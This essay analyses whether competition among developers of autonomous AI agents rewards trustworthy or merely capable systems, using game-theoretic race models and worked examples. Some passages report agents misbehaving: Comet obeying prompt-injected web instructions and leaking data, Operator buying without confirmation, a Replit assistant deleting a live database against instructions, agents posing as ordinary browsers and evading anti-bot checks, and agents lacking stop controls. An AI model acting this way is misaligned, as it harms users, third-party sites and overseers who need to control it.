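# Whether competition between developers of autonomous agents favours trustworthy systems over merely capable ones

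## What it means for an agent to be trustworthy, and who competes to sell agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world, for example by sending email, editing code or spending money. Companies sell agents to households as personal assistants and to businesses to automate office work, and many of these products run with little human supervision. Buyers want the work done, but they also have reason to want an agent that keeps their passwords safe, spends only what they approved and leaves strangers alone. People who study the industry disagree about whether competition rewards those qualities or only speed and skill.

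*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to take a general instruction, make at least three calls to outside tools (such as a browser) without further prompting, and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. On a five-level scale of autonomy, the user directs every step at level 1 and only watches at level 5. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5.

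A developer is a company that builds an agent or the model inside it. A deployer is a business that builds a developer's model or agent into its own product or work. The buyer pays for the agent, and a third party is anyone who neither sold nor bought it. One company can hold several of these roles. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells agents called Breeze that run on OpenAI's models. If a furniture shop uses HubSpot's template to set up an agent that answers enquiries, OpenAI and HubSpot are both developers, HubSpot is also a deployer of OpenAI's model, and the shop is both buyer and deployer. The person who receives the agent's email is a third party. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the business in such an arrangement fully controls, or can fully see, what the other contributed. Buyers also have far fewer models than agents to choose from, because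 nearly all of the 30 agents relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Third-party harm, which economists call an externality, falls on people outside the sale. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists it among the market failures of AI. The company has a weak incentive to prevent this harm because prevention costs it money, while other people bear the damage. The incentive is even weaker when the harm is diffuse, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

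### Capability, trustworthiness and trust

Capability is how often and how quickly an agent succeeds, and how difficult a task it can handle. Trustworthiness is how much the agent actually deserves to be relied on. Two agents can be equal in one and differ widely in the other.

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One always solves the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance of success on every task. A standard benchmark gives them the same score, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that distinguish them. One of these, consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs when a task is repeated several times. The first agent scores 1, and the second scores close to 0 given enough runs. A manager can therefore assign the first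 agent the tasks it reliably solves, but nobody can safely leave the second to do any of the tasks unsupervised.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Over those 24 months accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the open-ended research tasks. The newest models did, however, break the rules of the task much less often, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Reliability was similar across the three companies, which suggests that competition between them had not yet produced one clearly more reliable supplier. That conclusion rests on only two benchmarks, and companies have since released stronger models.

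Trustworthiness matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but when an unattended agent with the same record issues refunds, its mistakes reach customers directly.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, whether or not the agent deserves it. In *AI and Trust*, a talk from 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier separates interpersonal trust, which we place in a friend because of who they are, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and services will behave reliably and predictably. Interpersonal trust rests on morals and reputation. Social trust can extend to a parcel service with millions of customers because laws and security technology support it. Schneier argues that people already mistake companies for friends and will do so more readily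 with software that converses and knows their habits. The result could be a "double agent", an assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid its maker.

He also argues that the market will not supply social trust on its own, because companies maximise profit and will underinvest in their customers' security. This is an assertion about incentives, and one of his own examples is weak evidence against it. He says riding with strangers became safer after Uber put driver and passenger under constant surveillance and had them compete for star ratings, but Uber is a private company and built that system to sell rides.

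### Six safety properties

A safety property is one specific component of trustworthiness. Six of them cover most of what goes wrong with agents.

Reliability means an agent does its job consistently under ordinary variation. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions for each task without changing their meaning, as when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan", and found that many models' success depended on the wording. The same models coped well with tool failures that the researchers introduced.

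An agent is honest if its output accurately represents its work and what it is. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's browser agent Comet did not identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, attached a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website could confirm where they came from.

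An agent resists hijacking if it can process hostile text without obeying it. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could treat instructions planted in a web page as commands, an attack known as prompt injection, and that specially built links could extract data from the services a user had connected. Schneier describes the underlying weakness as a model's inability to tell legitimate data from malicious commands.

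An agent stays within its permissions if it does only what its user or owner has authorised. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, made a purchase without the required user confirmation. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Restraint toward outsiders applies to everyone the agent encounters except its customer. Many websites publish a file, robots.txt, listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and many agents that act for a user ignore it. Perplexity defends this by arguing that its assistant works just as a human assistant would. That is a fair point about fetching one page for one person, but it doesn't explain why an agent should need a disguise. The maker of another agent, Browser Use, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". This lack of restraint is a selling point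 because the buyer benefits while the burden falls on the website's owner.

The last property is that the agent accepts correction, meaning that people can stop, redirect or change it and it does not work around them. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Comet and of Browser Use's agent could not easily intervene between giving an instruction and the end of the task. For four other agents, they found no documented way to stop a run. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so these agents may have stop controls that are not documented.

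### Two contests

People arguing about competition in AI often confuse two contests. In the product market, companies sell agents and buyers choose among them. Several sellers can prosper at once, and an unhappy customer can leave. In the race to the most advanced AI, developers try to build the strongest model first. Customers have little direct say in who leads that race, and governments take a close interest in it because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important.

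The same companies take part in both, sometimes in the same week. In late September 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Less than a day later it launched Dots, always-on personal agents that run on the existing GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Someone could cite that week as evidence that OpenAI slows down for safety or that it hurries to match its rivals.

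Speed is valuable in either contest because of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain a developer gets from releasing before its rivals. According to Bengio and colleagues, this creates pressure because a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Personal agents could plausibly give the first developer such an advantage by making it a chore to switch. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can reach a user's email, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), and a person who has connected all of these to one agent would have to connect them again to try another. But the advantage does not always last. OpenAI pioneered agents that take over a web browser and was later developing features to counter newer products from SpaceX and Meta, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot,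 Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*.

Personal assistants were the most visible part of the market in late 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented Dots as OpenAI's answer to Meta's Muse. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 2 December OpenAI was extending Dots to a lower subscription tier. SpaceX has Grok Bot. According to *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026), two startups, Instinct and Town, won early enthusiasm before the large companies arrived. The market for business agents gets less attention but is more crowded. Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, IBM, SAP and HubSpot all had products in it by the end of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began as tools for programmers and can do other computer work as well.

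Fewer companies compete to build the most capable models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese startup Moonshot had 55, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Such scores cover only publicly available models, and the leading companies keep more capable ones in-house.

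Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists open-weight models from two other Chinese developers, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, among those it overtook. American developers of open-weight models include Amazon, which makes Ergo. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo 177 days behind. If those figures hold, a developer that reaches a new level of capability has about three months before a free download matches it.

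Open-weight models also compete in the product market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the best of them could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue, and described a fear that models will become a commodity with thin margins. Moonshot charges half what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer who runs a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards, so the developer's care has less effect on how the finished agent behaves.

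### A worked example

In the product market, a buyer's choice between a capable agent and a trustworthy one can depend on who pays for mistakes. Suppose each completed task is worth $10 to the buyer. Agent A completes 95% of its tasks and makes a serious error once in 200. Agent B completes 90% and makes a serious error once in 2,000. Each error does $2,000 of harm in total, and the two agents cost the same.

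| Value per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed work | $9.50 | $9.00 |
| To the buyer, who bears $1,000 of each error | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| To the buyer, who bears $100 of each error | $9.00 | $8.95 |
| To everyone, counting all the harm | −$0.50 | $8.00 |

A buyer who bears $1,000 of each error loses $5.00 a task to A's mistakes and 50 cents to B's, and so chooses B. A buyer who bears only $100 loses 50 cents a task to A's mistakes and 5 cents to B's, and chooses A because it comes out 5 cents ahead. Each error still does the same harm, but third parties now bear $9.50 of it for every task A performs. That is more than the $9.00 the buyer gains, so running A leaves the world worse off overall.

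A earns the buyer 50 cents more per task than B but makes 0.0045 more errors per task, so the buyer will prefer B if it bears more than $0.50 ÷ 0.0045, or about $111, of the harm from each error. That is under 6% of the harm, so a buyer can bear a small share of the damage and still choose well. The threshold rises with the gap in capability. If B completed only 80% of its tasks, the buyer would have to bear about $333 of each error before preferring it, though B would still be far better for everyone together.

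B's lower completion rate is one form of the alignment tax, the performance, money or time given up to make a system trustworthy. People disagree about how large this tax really is. The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows both error rates. A buyer who doesn't know them compares $9.50 with $9.00 and chooses A. The table also omits the value of being first, which is what developers are racing for.

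The three main positions differ over those gaps. The first is that racing erodes safety: each developer cuts precautions because its rivals do, though all would prefer that none did, which is a race to the bottom. The second is that buyers pay for trust, because few people will hand their money and accounts to an agent they cannot rely on, and that one developer's higher standard then forces the others to match it, a race to the top. The third is that developers build only the safety that buyers notice, so agents improve where failure hurts the customer but not where it hurts somebody else or goes undiscovered.

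## The case that racing rewards speed over safety

The claim that racing erodes safety does not depend on careless or greedy developers. It can hold even if everyone who runs an AI company is frightened of what the company might build. The argument has four premises:

1. Arriving first pays, and the gain lasts.
2. Precautions use up time, money or computing power that a developer could have spent on speed.
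3. A developer's own caution buys it little protection, either because a disaster hurts it just as much when a rival causes it, or because most of the harm lands on outsiders.
4. A developer cannot make its rivals slow down.

If all four hold, a developer that adds a month of testing bears the full burden of that month but gets only part of the benefit. Its rivals are in the same position, so each tests less than it would if they could all decide together. No developer can fix this alone, because one that returns to careful testing falls behind. In game theory, a race to the bottom is an example of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

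The second premise concerns only precautions that do not help a developer win. Competition already gives a developer a reason to fix an agent that deletes its customers' files, because few customers would choose it. The models below rest on the assumption that some precautions bring no such advantage.

The pressure to cut corners on safety also depends on how close the race is. Extra effort matters most when rivals are level. A developer far ahead or far behind can hardly change the result by cutting corners, so it has less reason to do so.

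### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the argument as a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

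A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the trailing team has two options:

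- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team then gets 1 − *e*, so losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must make up its deficit in capability by taking more risk, which means a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ.

Undercutting pays when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader tries to be safer than Δ/*e*, the trailing team gambles its way past. The leader then has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two of them ratchet downwards until *s* = Δ/*e*. At that point the trailing team is indifferent between losing and undercutting, and the leader has no reason to go lower because it already wins. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the winner's safety is

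*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that level the trailing team gains nothing by undercutting the leader, because losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and undercutting is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the trailing team would undercut it, because losing would be worth 0.3 and undercutting 0.4. The leader can take full precautions without being undercut only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

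The stronger team wins in each of these cases, as it would have if both teams had taken full precautions. The race therefore makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

More teams make disaster more likely because they narrow the gap between the best team and the second best. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ, so with *n* teams the average gap is µ/(*n* + 1). With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When µ is small, teams differ little in ability and can overtake by sacrificing a little safety, so as µ approaches zero they take no precautions.

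However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities range widely. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

### What rivals know about each other

In the same model, surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely as the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and a capability range of µ = 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows neither capability cannot tell whether a gamble would put it ahead. Two teams that learn they are level have a strong reason to take risks for even a small lead.

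Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced part of this result to an extreme assumption in the 2013 model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their own model, a better score only improves a team's odds, and they varied how decisive a small lead is. Teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, while teams that learn they are level cut corners on safety. When small leads are not very decisive, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge about rivals makes the race safer. The original warning against openness therefore applies only to races in which small leads are highly decisive.

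They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and this change raises the risk instead of lowering it. Teams that are behind tend to cut the most corners, and each team can rely on the others' precautions. That version is closer to the market for agents, where the tenth most popular assistant can leak a password as easily as the most popular one.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

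In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm has a limited budget instead of a fixed capability. It divides that budget between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Going faster lets any firm finish earlier, but a firm with rivals also takes some of their chance of winning.

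In their model, when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

An example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 50 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and any winner has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 on average, so no firm would start this race alone. But if a rival is going to win, staying out is worth −0.4 × 100 = −40, so a firm would rather win itself.

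This helps explain why some executives warn about AI while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation for the same reason, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines strategic preemption, or moving early to shut rivals out. It identifies a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that a larger potential catastrophe widens this region. The example above suggests how this can happen. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 200 instead of 100, winning is worth −50 and staying out is worth −80. The bet is far worse, but winning is still 30 better than staying out, so the firm has just as strong an incentive to win.

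This result depends on the loss to a firm that stays out. If the catastrophe hurt only the firm that caused it, staying out would be worth 0 and no firm would accept −10. When an agent issues the wrong refunds, for example, the seller and its customer usually suffer but a competitor does not. The result also weakens if one firm's restraint makes the others more careful. This can happen in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well.

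Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, it lowers the risk, because extra computing power can leave room for more safety work. Restricting access to chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

### Releasing too early, or too late

The model closest to an ordinary product market comes from Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it first and release it later. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it a liability *L*. If λ is the chance that a product is unsafe, the immediate value of releasing is

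*E* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*.

The authors focus on cases where this is negative, so the two firms may do better together by testing first. They then add a first-mover advantage. A firm whose early release proves safe keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives.

Suppose first that testing catches every unsafe product. A firm then learns nothing from early release that it couldn't learn from a test, so its only reason to release early is to enter the market before its rival. If both periods count equally, the gain from doing so, *P*, is (*k* − ½) times the chance that both products are safe. Both must be safe because otherwise there is no rival to beat.

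If the rival waits, releasing early is worth *E* + *P*. If the rival releases early too, it is worth *E*/2 + *P*, because the two firms split the market and with it the expected early loss. The outcome depends on the size of *P*:

- If *P* is larger than the whole expected loss, both firms release early whatever the other does.
- If *P* is between half the loss and all of it, a firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Both releasing and both waiting are equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the bad one a race driven by fear of missing out.
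- If *P* is smaller than half the loss, both wait.

If λ is 0.55 and *L* is 1, the expected early loss is 0.10. The table gives *P* and the result for different first-mover advantages, first when the two products' risks are unrelated and then when they are identical.

| Early firm's later market share | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020: both wait | 0.045: both wait |
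| 70% | 0.041: both wait | 0.090: either outcome |
| 80% | 0.061: either outcome | 0.135: both release early |

Whenever both release early, each is 0.05 worse off than if both had waited. Correlated risks add to the pressure to release early because they raise the chance that both products are safe, from 20% to 45% in this example, so the firms are more likely to compete for the same customers. This is relevant to agents because nearly all of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues catalogued ran on one of three families of models, and two agents built on the same model are likely to share its flaws.

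Imperfect testing can also make firms too slow to release. If tests miss a lot and the two products carry similar risks, each firm can learn about its own product's safety from its rival's release without releasing first, so each has a reason to wait for the other. One or both hold back even though their joint profits would be highest if both released. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the race to release gives way to this free-riding, and eventually to a range where both firms are right not to release early, and neither does. With equal weight on both periods and *L* = 1, that last range begins at a risk of about 73%.

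Greater danger therefore slows this race, but not in the suicide region. This is because each firm in Choi and colleagues' model bears only the losses from its own failures and can protect itself by waiting, whereas waiting does not protect a firm from a shared catastrophe.

The early race depends mostly on the lasting market share. If customers could switch as easily as they signed up, *k* would be one half, *P* would be zero, and with perfect testing both firms would wait. Choi and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lasting share: early users supply data that improves the product, and a personal agent that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. They also acknowledge research suggesting that the data advantage is weaker when learning soon levels off. OpenAI's short-lived lead in browser agents is another reason for some doubt that an early lead lasts.

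The same advantage can also represent what customers pay for a product that has already proved safe in use. If buyers reward a track record, and firms can build one only by releasing a product, then buyers' caution gives firms a reason to release early. This possibility weakens the hope that demand for trust will slow the race.

Two simplifications limit the model. Firms can wait for better information but cannot spend money to make a product safer, so chance determines whether it is safe. The model also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm, but withdrawing an agent that has already published someone's medical records would not.

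### Whether anyone dares to stop first

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement should be hard when both sides want it.

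In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster that ends all profits could happen at any moment. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

In the first case, the rival's technology stays fixed. If another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm should continue. It should stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 3%. In general, a firm continues while the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the disaster hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

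Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both have reached the point where the hazard equals the growth in profits from advancing against a rival that has stopped. If one firm stops there, the other no longer gains by continuing, so it stops too. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Carrying on isn't worth it even in the best case, where the rival stands still, so no equilibrium goes past this point. Nor does any equilibrium stop short of the point where a monopolist would stop, so competition carries the technology at least as far as a monopoly would, and often further.

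The hazard at which firms stop can still be dangerously high. In one of the paper's examples, two evenly matched firms stop at a hazard of 0.3 when their market shares don't depend on who is ahead, but continue until it reaches 0.8 when their shares are sensitive to a lead.

Slow detection can remove the ceiling altogether. If a firm stops racing and its rival doesn't notice for a while, the rival keeps racing and takes the firm's customers, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection takes long enough, a firm never gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

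In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, the average delay in detection is long enough only if it exceeds 15 units of time, while at the example's hazard rate a disaster arrives after one unit on average. A few weeks of secrecy would be far too short. If detection is fairly quick, the firms overshoot the ceiling by a period roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage than delay. In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be of a kind that will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the model's formulas make racing to ruin certain if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%. Above about 17%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the danger is milder, firms need more trust in each other to stop, because stopping is less urgent. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, racing is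 certain unless each firm puts that chance above about 38%.

Quicker detection of whether a rival has stopped racing does not always help when firms distrust each other. It rewards a firm that stops first, because the rival responds sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing to race until the other has visibly stopped, and if both firms reason this way, neither will stop first.

Irreversible stopping is the strongest assumption here, since a company that halts a project can usually restart it. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. Firms show restraint if the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint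 is not. When it is high, firms can sustain restraint, and perpetual racing is ruled out. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

A pause is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. That is a realistic worry when the leading companies keep their strongest systems in-house. But firms in this model care only about lost profits, and a pause would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

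### How large the effect could be

None of these models realistically estimates the size of the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts to do so for a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three developers divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, with safety research fixed at 5%. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three would have earned.

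| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule on research sets the pace for all | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The reasoning behind the table concerns how much safety a month of delay must buy before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, a month is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the cost of being paid a month later. A racing developer's threshold is

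*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is that monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly arrival dates affect the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that the prize makes up. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times as high as under a common rule. The 0.75% is the cost of waiting, tripled because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

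The contest and developers' failure to count all the danger they create both raise risk, and each multiplies the other's effect. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after developers have started counting all of that danger closes only 39% of the gap.

One cautious developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, which is only 27% of the drop under a common rule. As in the earlier models, more developers raise the risk, from a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing developers to 81% with four.

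The 18 months and the 75% risk for racing developers are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if the race were that bad, but it is not independent evidence that it is. If the risk for racing developers is set at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the difference. The best common rule also nearly halts capability research, giving it 0.06% of computing power. If the delay can last no more than a year, nearly half of the worlds in the model still end in catastrophe.

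The model's most important limitation for the market in agents is that customers do not affect developers' payoffs. It therefore leaves out any pressure for safety that comes from buyers.

### From the race for advanced AI to the sale of agents

Most of these models describe a race with a finish line, a prize that goes mainly to the winner, and a disaster that ruins everyone. The market for agents seldom works that way. The company with the second-best assistant still has customers and can release an improved version next month. It may even gain if a rival's agent leaks users' passwords. Choi and colleagues allow for this in their model, where if both firms release early and only one product turns out to be safe, the safe firm takes the whole market.

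A more limited version of the argument applies to product markets. It requires that early release bring a lasting advantage and that sellers not pay for the harm their products cause, but it does not require a catastrophe. An agent that ignores websites' rules or floods strangers with email can cause such harm in ordinary use. A developer that spends an extra month preventing such harm to outsiders releases its agent a month later and gains no sales from the work.

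The two contests are also linked because both depend on the same model. If a developer cuts testing short to reach a new level of capability first, every agent built on that model inherits any flaws the skipped tests would have found. The developer's gain from rushing depends on how long its lead lasts. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, while a three-month head start multiplies them by only about 1.25. In December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by roughly three months. The comparison is loose, since it covers only released models, but it suggests a weaker incentive to rush than a winner-take-all race would create.

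Personal assistants seem most exposed to the race that Choi and colleagues describe, because switching takes effort and the products are built on the same few models. Business agents are probably less exposed where a customer can try two of them on the same work and keep the better one.

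## The case that buyers pay for trust

Most racing models leave out the customer's choices. A customer who takes on an agent also decides whether it may send email or only read it, make payments or only draft them, and work through the night or must stop for approval at every step. The agent can earn money only from work the customer is willing to hand over. People who expect the market to favour trustworthy agents therefore argue that trustworthiness makes capability more valuable, so a developer that neglects it loses sales.

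### What an owner dares to hand over

Suppose a company has tasks worth $10 each, and an employee can check an agent's work on a task for $6 and catch every mistake. Agents C and D are equally fast and finish the same tasks, but C makes a serious mistake once in 200 tasks and D once in 2,000. With checking, either agent is worth $4 a task. Without checking, an agent is worth $10 minus the average cost of its mistakes per task, so the company will skip the checks when that average is below $6. This is true for C if each mistake costs less than $1,200, and for D if each costs less than $12,000.

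| Cost of one mistake | Value of C per task | Value of D per task |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $7.50, unchecked | $9.75, unchecked |
| $5,000 | $4.00, checked | $7.50, unchecked |
| $20,000 | $4.00, checked | $4.00, checked |

For tasks on which a mistake costs $5,000, the company would pay up to $3.50 more per task for D. The difference grows as the agents become more capable. If each agent could do 1,000 tasks a day but the staff can check only 100, C earns $400 a day and D earns $7,500. Making C faster would not increase its earnings, because the staff cannot check any more tasks.

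In the last row of the table, however, where a mistake costs $20,000, D is ten times as reliable as C but worth no more, because the company still has to check everything. A developer gets no reward for making an agent more trustworthy unless owners stop checking its work as a result. The example also assumes that the company pays for every mistake.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose building this logic into systems where agents hire one another. A new or unreliable agent would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while an agent with a long good record would work with little intervention. Damage to that record would then reduce the agent's future earnings. The proposal also sets stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as making a trade or deleting a database. An owner who can easily verify a result, such as a mathematical proof, needs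 hardly any trust in the agent. Buyers should therefore pay more for trustworthiness when work is open-ended and harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a flattering record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

Owners can benefit from delegating to an agent they do not completely trust. People hand their savings to a financial adviser whose fees they dislike because the adviser's skill is worth more to them than the fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this is rational for an owner who is unsure what an agent believes and wants. They find that she should let the agent make every decision she might face only if it is almost perfectly aligned with her, meaning that if she learned exactly what it believed and wanted, she would rank her options as it does. To hand over one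 kind of decision, she only has to expect the agent to get better results than she would on average. An agent that knows more than she does can do this even if its goals differ from hers.

This result supports the delegation argument for some buyers and weakens it for others. A personal assistant with someone's email, bank login and calendar will face many kinds of decisions, so its buyer has reason to want it highly aligned. But a company that needs an agent only to sort invoices can rationally choose the more capable of two products even if that product is less aligned. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent gets into different situations. It may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its owner would never have faced alone. If those situations are bad enough, the owner should keep the work herself even though she trusts the agent's judgement.

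### The race to the top

If buyers reward trustworthiness, one developer could raise the standard of the whole industry by making its own systems more trustworthy. Once rivals caught up, the leader would have to improve again to stay distinctive. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values the aim to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers would have to "compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". Anthropic considers reliable and secure systems a shared responsibility, and adds that "the market agrees".

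Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to put pressure on rivals and eventually inspire binding regulation. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. These rivals followed Anthropic's lead in publishing policies, but that does not show that any customer paid for the difference in safety policy.

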